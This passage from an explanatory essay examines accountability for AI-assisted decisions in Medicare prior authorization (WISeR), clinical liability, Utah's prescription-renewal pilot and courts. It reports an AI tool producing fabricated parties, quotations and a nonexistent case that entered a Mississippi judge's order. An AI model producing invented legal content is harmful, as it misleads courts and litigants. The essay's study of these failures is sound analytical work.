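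Repairing the damage may be the hardest part. Once the court had rejected averaging, the Australian government could search its records for every debt based on it and refund hundreds of thousands of people who had never complained, because the same error had affected them all. An AI agent's errors vary, so a ruling on one would settle very little for the rest, and the agency would have to reopen the cases one at a time. If the agency has not kept the agent's logs, claimants will have to find evidence such as old payslips themselves, as they did in Australia.

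## Who answers when AI helps decide a patient's care?

A refund years later, like those Australia gave for its false debts, does little for someone who has spent two months in pain waiting for an injection. Insurers now use AI to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and clinicians use it to decide which treatment to give. The main public example of insurers' use is WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. It began on 1 January 2026 in Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people.

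### From the doctor to the company and back

WISeR relies on prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to confirm before treatment that it will pay. The private companies that run Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, or almost two for every member (AcademyHealth, 2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, made about one for every 50 people it covered.

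The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, extended the requirement to 13 kinds of service, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. It assigned a different technology company to each of six states. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. About 207,500 people in these states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

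Suppose a doctor in Spokane, Washington, wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. She sends the medical records to Virtix, directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills. Virtix compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Its software may approve the request without a person looking at it, but a clinician must review every refusal. Virtix should normally answer within 72 hours.

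If the answer is no, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. She can also go ahead with the injection after warning the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. The contractor then rejects the bill, and only that rejection can be formally appealed under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A patient who cannot risk having to pay therefore has no formal appeal and depends on the doctor being willing to keep asking.

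Doctors may skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill after treatment and before payment, which can take weeks or months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that doctors had little real choice. Its lawyers also found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, because the contractor must follow their decisions. The contractor issues refusals that it did not decide on and cannot change. The company that made the decision answers to CMS, and the patient has no direct way to question it.

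### How the companies earn money

CMS pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. It pays the WISeR companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for each qualifying refusal depends on four quantities:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

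The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends in the region when a patient receives the service. The discount removes the savings that the ordinary contractors would have made anyway, so if they used to reject 3 per cent of such claims, CMS takes off 3 per cent. The payment rate is the company's share. It can reach 20 per cent, according to a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quoted in Courthouse News. The quality adjustment lowers the payment if the company is slow or inaccurate.

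For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000, a company with a 20 per cent rate and a perfect quality score would earn $194 (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20) for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

CMS included several protections against wrongful refusals. A company earns nothing for a refusal if it later approves the resubmitted request, and must return its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. It receives only one payment for repeated refusals of the same treatment, and pays to review every resubmission. The company therefore loses money on a wrongful refusal that the doctor fights.

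A company earns as much from an unchallenged wrongful refusal as from a correct one, unless an audit catches it, and few people appeal. Low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that EFF obtained. A company that lost the full 10 per cent could recover the money by increasing its paid refusals by about 11 per cent. CMS can also withhold all payment or expel a company, and those threats probably matter more than the reduction for low scores.

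### The agency's case

CMS has good reasons to look for waste. Its request for applications cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, and an official estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of little clinical value. Such services can hurt people, since an unnecessary operation still carries risks of bleeding and infection.

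The agency also has evidence that prior authorization can work without obvious harm. In an earlier programme, Medicare required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys, and evaluators found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Medicare's half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient procedures that included eyelid surgery and vein treatment fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, and CMS attributes part of the drop to prior authorization.

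CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the programme leaves the coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. Doctors also benefit from an approval because they know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. Those whose requests almost always meet the rules can earn an exemption, which CMS planned to introduce in Washington state in July, according to the National Law Review. CMS responds to the charge that a machine refuses care by saying that a licensed clinician makes every recommendation against payment.

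Skin substitutes are the service that best supports the agency's case. KFF found that traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, or 83 per cent of its spending on all the WISeR services. But most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not affect. In January 2026 CMS introduced a fixed national price that it expected to cut this spending by nearly 90 per cent. Most of the patients who now need approval want other services, usually for back or joint pain, and spending on those services had barely grown.

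### The released records

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the programme. In September, Cohen (2026) presented roughly the first 1,000 pages in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. In the early months, the companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

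These 20,000 refusals can't be counted as 20,000 patients who went without care, because doctors could resubmit requests and some requests may have concerned the same person. It is also unclear how many refusals were correct. CMS would expect a high refusal rate if doctors had been ordering many unjustified procedures, but critics would also expect one because the companies earn money by refusing. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the files to tell these explanations apart.

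CMS noticed the problems early. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March, and that came out in a second release in October. CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. It told Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete, and questioned its pattern of refusals. Innovaccer had missed both the original and the extended date for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

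Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline.

In this respect CMS was a working forum in Bovens's sense, because it questioned the companies, judged their answers and threatened consequences. The public could follow the exchange only because EFF went to court. Congress had even less opportunity to act in advance. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, but the health department, CMS's parent, regarded its notice as only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution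 to overturn WISeR. The temporary spending law that has left WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Did patients get less care?

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first measurement in the medical journal *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026).

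Their method, difference-in-differences, removes changes that happened everywhere. If injections had fallen by 5 per cent in the other states and by 20 per cent in the WISeR states, the programme's estimated effect would be only the extra 15 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the programme.

Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the comparison states, and the other WISeR services as a group fell by 19.5 per cent. Neprash and Barnett also looked at procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, these showed no real drop, which makes it unlikely that some other change in the six states explains the result.

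The study does not show whether the patients needed the care they did not receive, which Neprash called the key question the researchers could not yet answer. With a 15 per cent fall, most of the missed injections might have done nothing, or they might have let people walk. Billing records alone will not settle this, so researchers would need to know how the patients fared afterwards, for instance whether they took more painkillers or had surgery instead. CMS has said it may track such outcomes.

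Money Talks News reports that the fall in injections was about 21 per cent in the first three months and about 9 per cent in the next three. The companies' worst technical failures also came in the first months, so broken portals, unsent letters and doctors who had not yet learned the procedure may account for part of the early drop. For the other services, though, the fall hardly changed, going from 21 to 18 per cent.

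### How much of the harm came from AI?

The evidence of harm from WISeR is fairly strong. Critics often describe WISeR as AI denying care to the elderly, but the evidence that AI caused the harm is weak because WISeR changed several things at once.

Some of the burden would exist even if the companies had used only paper. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for an injection in his spine. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that in February he learned on one of these trips that he now needed approval. He had to come back a month or so later, and spent ten hours on the road for one injection. The delay came from the approval requirement, not from an algorithm misjudging his case. AcademyHealth's review finds that prior authorization reliably reduces use of the services it covers,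 so the declines in the *JAMA* study are roughly what one would expect from any new approval requirement.

Delays were also common at insurers before WISeR. Between 2021 and 2024, insurers refused to cover spinal surgery for 460 of the more than 7,000 patients studied at one orthopaedic practice. About 81 per cent of those refused eventually had the operation, after an average delay of almost 16 days, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Analysis finds prior authorization delays elective spine surgery without cutting costs* (2026). The academy represents surgeons, who have an interest in the result.

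Other harm came from software that did not work and companies that were not ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its system was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the work was complete, EFF reports. In March, doctors dealing with Innovaccer complained of waiting weeks for answers while patients cried in pain. If the company was still following its plan, some of these patients were waiting for approvals it intended to grant automatically.

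The payment formula could cause wrongful refusals with or without AI, because a clinician whose employer earns money from refusals is also under pressure to refuse care. Innovaccer, Virtix and the other companies all work under the same formula, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. CMS could test that effect by paying one company a flat fee per review and comparing its audited error rate with the others'.

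AI could do harm if it misread records or misapplied a coverage rule and the clinician then accepted its view. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* notes that critics warn of automation bias, especially among reviewers with heavy workloads. A company can also truthfully say that its AI only approves requests even if the AI influences refusals. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that Cohere says its technology is never used to deny care. But if software approves the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician, the clinician knows that it has already failed to approve each of them.

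EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. The records listed on EFF's case page include contracts, audit rules and status reports, but no such tests. Parker Poe points out that the findings against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI. A case-by-case record of the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the length of the review would be useful evidence.

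One patient's case shows why that missing record matters. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington state, sought an injection for severe back pain in February. Virtix refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could not drive or leave the house while he waited, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a leading opponent of WISeR. The report does not give the reason for the refusal, which might have been a missing document, a software error or a clinician's misjudgment. The later approval resolved the payment problem, but nobody had to answer for the delay.

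### When a clinician follows or rejects AI advice

A hospital patient can usually identify a person to question. Under American malpractice law, an injured patient must show that a clinician's care fell below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the injury. Advice from an AI system does not replace that standard.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines when doctors are liable for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. Suppose the standard dose of a cancer drug is 15 units and an AI system recommends 25 for a particular patient. A doctor who gives 25 and injures the patient is likely to be liable, because she departed from the standard. A doctor who gives 15 is probably not liable, even if 25 would have saved the patient's life. The law thus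 encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and discourages them from following the advice that might help patients most. This could reverse once most competent doctors rely on a system, because ignoring it may then be negligent.

Juries may not follow the legal analysis exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A doctor gained no similar protection by rejecting AI advice to give unusual care.

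In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was the same in each version, but about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 73 per cent when an AI system had flagged the bleeding and 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. These were online experiments with short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Still, a radiologist who knows that the system logs every flag has a reason to order a further scan whenever it raises one, even when she is fairly sure the flag is wrong.

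The hospital may be liable as well, both for its employees' negligence and for choosing or maintaining a system badly. It is harder to hold the vendor liable. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product under the rules that make manufacturers pay for defects, and some vendors' contracts pass the risk to the hospital. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) relied largely on cases about older software because so few court decisions concerned AI.

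The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, including AI, and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. In some technically complex cases, a court may presume that the product was defective.

When patients cannot hold the vendor responsible, most of the burden falls on the clinician, who usually cannot inspect the system and may have lost some skill at working without it. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but it puts little pressure on the people who could fix the system unless hospitals insist on contracts that make the vendor share the cost of its errors.

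### What must patients be told?

Doctors must generally tell patients about the important risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it. American courts have not usually required them to describe every tool or source behind a recommendation, such as a textbook they consulted. By that reasoning, doctors need no separate consent for many clinical uses of AI.

Since January 2025, California clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to label each message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. Texas has gone further since January 2026 by requiring health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, normally no later than the day of the treatment.

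A line in the admission forms saying that the hospital "may use AI" would be of little use to a patient. It would help her more to know that the system had recommended a different drug and her doctor had disagreed, because she could then ask why or seek a second opinion. California's exception removes the label in cases where a hurried clinician may have approved a text without much thought. The exception is defensible if the clinician actually reviews the text, because the clinician is then responsible for all of it.

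### Utah lets a system renew prescriptions

Utah's pilot removes the clinician from most individual decisions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient goes online, and the system checks their prescription history and asks about symptoms and side effects. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Because it sends the renewal itself, the system is an AI agent, and each renewal that no doctor has reviewed is an automated decision.

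The terms announced in January covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system was to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Utah could permit this because a state programme lets officials relax some rules for companies that test AI under supervision. The benefit could be considerable, since people who run out of blood-pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment may go without treatment.

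Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the system, so there should be money for an injured patient. But a medical board cannot call the software to a hearing or take away its licence. The company has to account for the system instead, and Utah can end the agreement if the account is unsatisfactory. American law has not settled whether a court should compare such a system with a competent doctor or treat it as a possibly defective product.

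The evidence available at the launch was thin. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and agreement with a doctor does not prove that either was right. The review of 250 renewals is a better test, but a small one. Even if doctors found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (three divided by the number of cases, a standard rule for 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

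Automatic approval of clear cases, which WISeR also allows, is less safe here than in welfare, because wrongly approving a prescription is often more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. For example, a patient's kidneys may have weakened since her last blood test, making her usual dose too high. She would have no reason to complain about getting the renewal she asked for, so the state would have to track patients' later test results and hospital visits to find the error.

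## Can a court use AI to reach a judgment and still answer for it?

The losing side in a court case has a strong reason to read the decision closely, unlike a patient who gets the prescription she asked for. Courts also have long-established procedures for correcting their mistakes. So they should be better placed than a welfare agency or an insurer to use AI and still answer for the result. A case in Mississippi tested those procedures.

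### How judges answer for their decisions

Judges account for their decisions mainly by publishing reasons. The losing side can then see which facts and rules decided the case, and an appeal court, the forum in Bovens's sense, can check both and overturn the decision.

Other procedures deal with the judge personally. An American federal judge must step aside (recusal) if people could reasonably question the judge's impartiality, and an appeal court can reassign a case to another judge. Anyone may file a misconduct complaint, but it cannot simply argue that a ruling was wrong, because that is a matter for appeal. A council of judges can reprimand the judge or stop assigning the judge new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge who has life tenure. The losing party cannot sue the judge for damages, because judges are immune from such claims for their rulings.

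The system therefore depends heavily on the published reasons. If a language model wrote them, an appeal court can still check whether they are legally sound, but finding out whether the judge weighed the evidence is much harder.

### An order with invented plaintiffs

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and the discussion of certain "divisive concepts" in public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June. Their case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, went to Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the court can hear full arguments.

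Much of the order was fabricated. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that it listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. The order also cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record, and stated without evidence that three universities or colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists four phrases, including "critical race theory", that the order quoted from the law but that do not appear in it.

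The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state asked Wingate to put the first version back so that an appeal court would have a complete record. He refused on 1 August, calling the errors clerical, and declined to explain them further, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is over. The injunction incorporated the corrected order, as the appeal judges noted in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

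Wingate gave an explanation only in October 2025, after Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him about the order. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to compile public information from the docket. He said an early draft was then entered on the docket without the usual reviews, which include a citation check. He said he had dealt with the clerk's conduct, and that a second clerk would now review every draft and staff would attach a printed copy of each case cited.

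This explains the first order better than the second. By the second, the chambers knew that the draft was unreliable and had edited it to remove the false parties, but the corrected version still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist.

### What the appeal court objected to

On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, overturned the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. In a written opinion, Judge Jerry Smith criticized both the invented material and Wingate's legal reasoning, and these criticisms are easy to confuse.

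The legal criticism concerns a test from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. When someone challenges a whole law rather than one use of it, the judge must first work out what the law covers. The judge must then decide whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, as Stieber (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*. Smith found that Wingate had disregarded this test and accepted the plaintiffs' claims with little consideration of the state's arguments. A judge can make these mistakes without AI, and they would probably have been enough to overturn the injunction.

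The invented material mattered more to the change of judge. When deciding whether to reassign a case, the Fifth Circuit asks whether the judge would struggle to set aside earlier views, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and whether starting again would waste too much work. In passages reproduced in The National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026), Smith observed that Wingate had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Smith thought embarrassment might now tempt Wingate to prove he had been right all along.

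Smith also wrote that the court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. This reads more like a jibe than a finding. Wingate said the tool only gathered information for a draft, and the public evidence does not establish that AI supplied the legal argument. Only one of the other two judges joined Smith's opinion. The third, Catharina Haynes, agreed with its final paragraph, which overturned the injunction and ordered the reassignment.

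The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. In February the same court had fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing a brief written largely by AI without verifying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). In the Mississippi case, the parties bore most of the consequences. The plaintiffs lost their injunction and must argue for a new one before another judge, and the state could not enforce parts of its law for more than a year because of a badly reasoned order.

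### Who caught the errors

| Problem | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| False parties, quotations and declarations | The state's lawyers | Two days after the order |
| The nonexistent *Cousins* case | A newspaper, then the appeal judges | July 2025, then August 2026 |
| A clerk's use of AI | The Senate inquiry, through Wingate's reply | October 2025 |
| Failure to apply the *Moody* test | The appeal judges | October 2026 |

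Opposing lawyers were the fastest check because they knew who was in the case. Mississippi Today, a news site, found the problem with *Cousins* by searching for the case, yet the citation stayed in the order for another 13 months. Smith wrote that his appeal panel was lucky to have the original order, because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate had said that the clerk's office would keep a copy too, so the order was not lost, but the panel might not have seen it without the state's copy.

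The safeguards worked under favourable conditions. One side was a state attorney general's office, and reporters were watching. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer has neither advantage. The errors were also easy to recognise once someone looked, because a search won't find a nonexistent case. If an AI summary had left out a real witness's statement, there would have been no false name to look up, and the order might have seemed sound.

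Other judges have issued orders like Wingate's. Lawyers alerted Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, to false quotations and other errors in one of his rulings. He attributed the errors to an intern's use of AI and has since banned generative AI for research and drafting in his chambers. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

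### How judges use AI

The best figures for the federal courts come from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 judges in four types of federal court, and 112 answered. Of those, about 62 per cent had used at least one of 12 AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, and judges preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots.

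The survey's sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. Judges with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to reply, and only six appeal judges did. The survey is a year old, so judges' use of AI has probably grown since.

About a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI and a fifth prohibited it, while others discouraged it without a formal ban or had no official policy. Almost half said court administrators had not offered them any AI training. Wingate's clerk therefore worked in a system where each judge largely sets the AI rules for their own office.

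In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu how he uses AI. He gives the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case, and may ask it for questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided. Two state judges in the same article also said that they decide first. If so, the AI's draft resembles the template that a clerk might use for a routine order. But an outsider has to take the judge's word for it, because the finished ruling looks the same whether the decision came before or after the draft.

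Although Rodriguez had been open about using AI, the Fifth Circuit did not know whether AI had helped to produce a decision of his that it was reviewing in February 2026, in a case about Texas election law. The judges knew from a newspaper interview that he had used AI in an election case, but wrote that it was uncertain whether this was the one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026).

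### California's trials of an AI clerk

Two large California courts are testing a tool for judges that researches the law, summarises motions and drafts orders. The company Learned Hand built it using language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the tests, drawing on the contracts and the courts' emails.

Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool for civil cases, including help with tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that a California judge issues before a hearing so that the parties can argue against them. Riverside County is paying $10,000, and seven attorneys there use the tool mainly for research memos. Riverside officials said it does not draft tentative rulings.

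Both courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who asks AI for a ten-page draft, changes one paragraph and signs it does not have to tell anyone. The courts would not say whether litigants know that the tool is being tried on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, though the contract also allows tests on live cases.

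A reasonable defence of the narrow rule is that judges do not announce which clerk drafted a ruling either. But human clerks are employees whom judges choose and can question about a draft, and different judges have different clerks. If hundreds of judges used the same AI clerk, a flaw in how it reads a certain kind of motion could affect all their courtrooms. Disclosure would let lawyers look for that flaw while a ruling was still tentative and easy to change.

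The Los Angeles contract also has a plan for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, including on motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. One judge who heard a presentation in March said that colleagues had described using the tool on petitions under the state's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. The tool would draft a tentative decision on whether a petition should go further. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court's executive officer and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any plan to use the tool on these petitions, but the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

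Klapper argues that AI has an advantage over human judges because people can test it for bias. That is a good argument for publishing the tests. The company says it checks for bias and accuracy, but by May it had not released any results.

### Brazil's Resolution 615

In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted Resolution 615, which sets national rules for judges who use AI. Brazil has about 80 million pending cases, and its judges each issue an average of nine decisions per working day. Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes the resolution in the lecture *AI and Civil Justice*.

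The resolution strongly favours AI tools that the courts provide. Judges may subscribe to a private language model instead, but they are then personally and entirely responsible for the decision and the information in it. They must complete training before using either kind of tool, and data-protection law generally prevents them from entering confidential documents into private models. Judges can choose whether to mention AI in a written decision, but the court's internal system must automatically register its use.

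If the log works, people should be able to learn that AI helped with an order without needing a senator's letter. A court can log its own software more easily than an AI subscription on a clerk's laptop. Much also depends on who may read the log, as with the UAE's control tower. If only supervisors can read it, they could investigate a judge whose AI-assisted rulings were often overturned, but the losing party may never learn that AI was used.

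The rule on responsibility gives judges a reason to use approved tools, presumably by design. But Briggs notes that judges have no equivalent liability when they use those tools. Judges who follow the council's preference will therefore do most of their AI work with the tools whose output they have the least personal reason to check.

### Does AI advice change what judges decide?

American judges were getting advice from computers long before language models. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not examine how it had weighed the facts about him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court ruled that judges could consider such scores but could not let them determine the sentence,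 and it required a written warning about the scores' limits. Judges can follow this rule only if they know how much a score has influenced them.

Researchers have since tested that influence, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews their work. In the first randomised field trial, which involved 1,891 cases, judges received a risk score in some cases and decided the others without one. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. They might have made many of these decisions anyway, so that figure may overstate their deference to the score. The trial found no significant difference between the two groups of cases in how often judges misjudged who would reoffend.

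Other studies also find that judges often reject such advice. Virginia introduced a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but its influence on sentences declined over time. Judges there tended to be more lenient than the score recommended with offenders who were married or employed, and to give Black offenders longer sentences than it implied. A study of 62 judges found that some made better predictions than an algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less accurate judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Letting judges overrule an algorithm therefore helps defendants only if the judges use that power well.

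These results are mildly reassuring about automation bias, but they may not apply to language models. A judge who receives a risk score still has to read the file, whereas an AI draft can replace that reading. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence about a judge who receives a finished ruling, and the review does not cover tools that generate text.

Most experiments with language models have compared them with judges rather than testing judges who use them. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome precedent supported. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent had little effect on them, while the opposite was true of GPT-4o. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a car-accident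 case in which the legal question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test.

On problems with a right answer, then, AI can apply the law more reliably than judges do. That counts strongly in its favour, because a litigant with the law on her side should not have to depend on luck. The war-crimes result is harder to interpret, because people can disagree about whether judges should ignore sympathy, as the model did, or leave room for mercy. Neither experiment shows how a judge and a model would decide a case together.

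### Would the litigant still have a human judge?

People who want AI to do more in court point first to delay. A correct judgment that arrives after five years may be worthless to a small business waiting for its money. They also point to inconsistency, since studies of asylum cases find extreme differences between judges even where courts assign cases at random. Software could apply one standard to everyone at little cost. Klapper says that hiring more people will not keep pace with the growth in cases, but does not propose replacing judges.

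Briggs accepts much of this. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims because people can now draft them with cheap AI. English civil courts used to earn a surplus of about £100 million a year but lost it during the pandemic, and he doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. He therefore thinks courts will need AI themselves. He has little objection to using it for summaries, early research or checking a judge's spelling, but he thinks these uses will not save enough time and expects pressure to let AI decide cases.

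An AI agent could soon plan how to handle a case, reach a conclusion and write a first draft of the judgment. Briggs asks whether the litigant would really be getting the human judge the public expects if the judge only approved the plan and reviewed the draft. He also doubts that judges who mostly review would keep their skills.

He says the public must decide, since it depends on the courts and pays for them. He guesses that people would accept a robot's ruling on a second-hand kettle bought on eBay but would want a human to rule when their liberty, home or access to their children was at stake. He expects what people accept to change over time, and wants full transparency about how far AI assists or replaces judges.

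One could object that judges already sign drafts written by clerks, and that few litigants feel they were denied a human judge. The practice is common enough to make Briggs's question a matter of degree. Accountability seems to depend on whether the judge knows the case well enough to have reached a different result. A judge who has read the filings and heard the argument can reject a bad draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but one who has seen only the draft can correct little beyond its grammar.

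Courts are already making the choice Briggs wants to leave to the public, which is the harder problem for his position. In Los Angeles, the court made that choice through a software contract, and some judges learned of it from a presentation. Until recently, the judge who chairs the court's technology committee did not know that the tool might be extended beyond civil cases.

Private arbitration avoids part of this difficulty because the parties can choose the procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs dispute resolution outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's case, and the parties can confirm that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises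 if necessary and signs. This is close to the arrangement that worries Briggs, except that the parties know about it in advance and can refuse.

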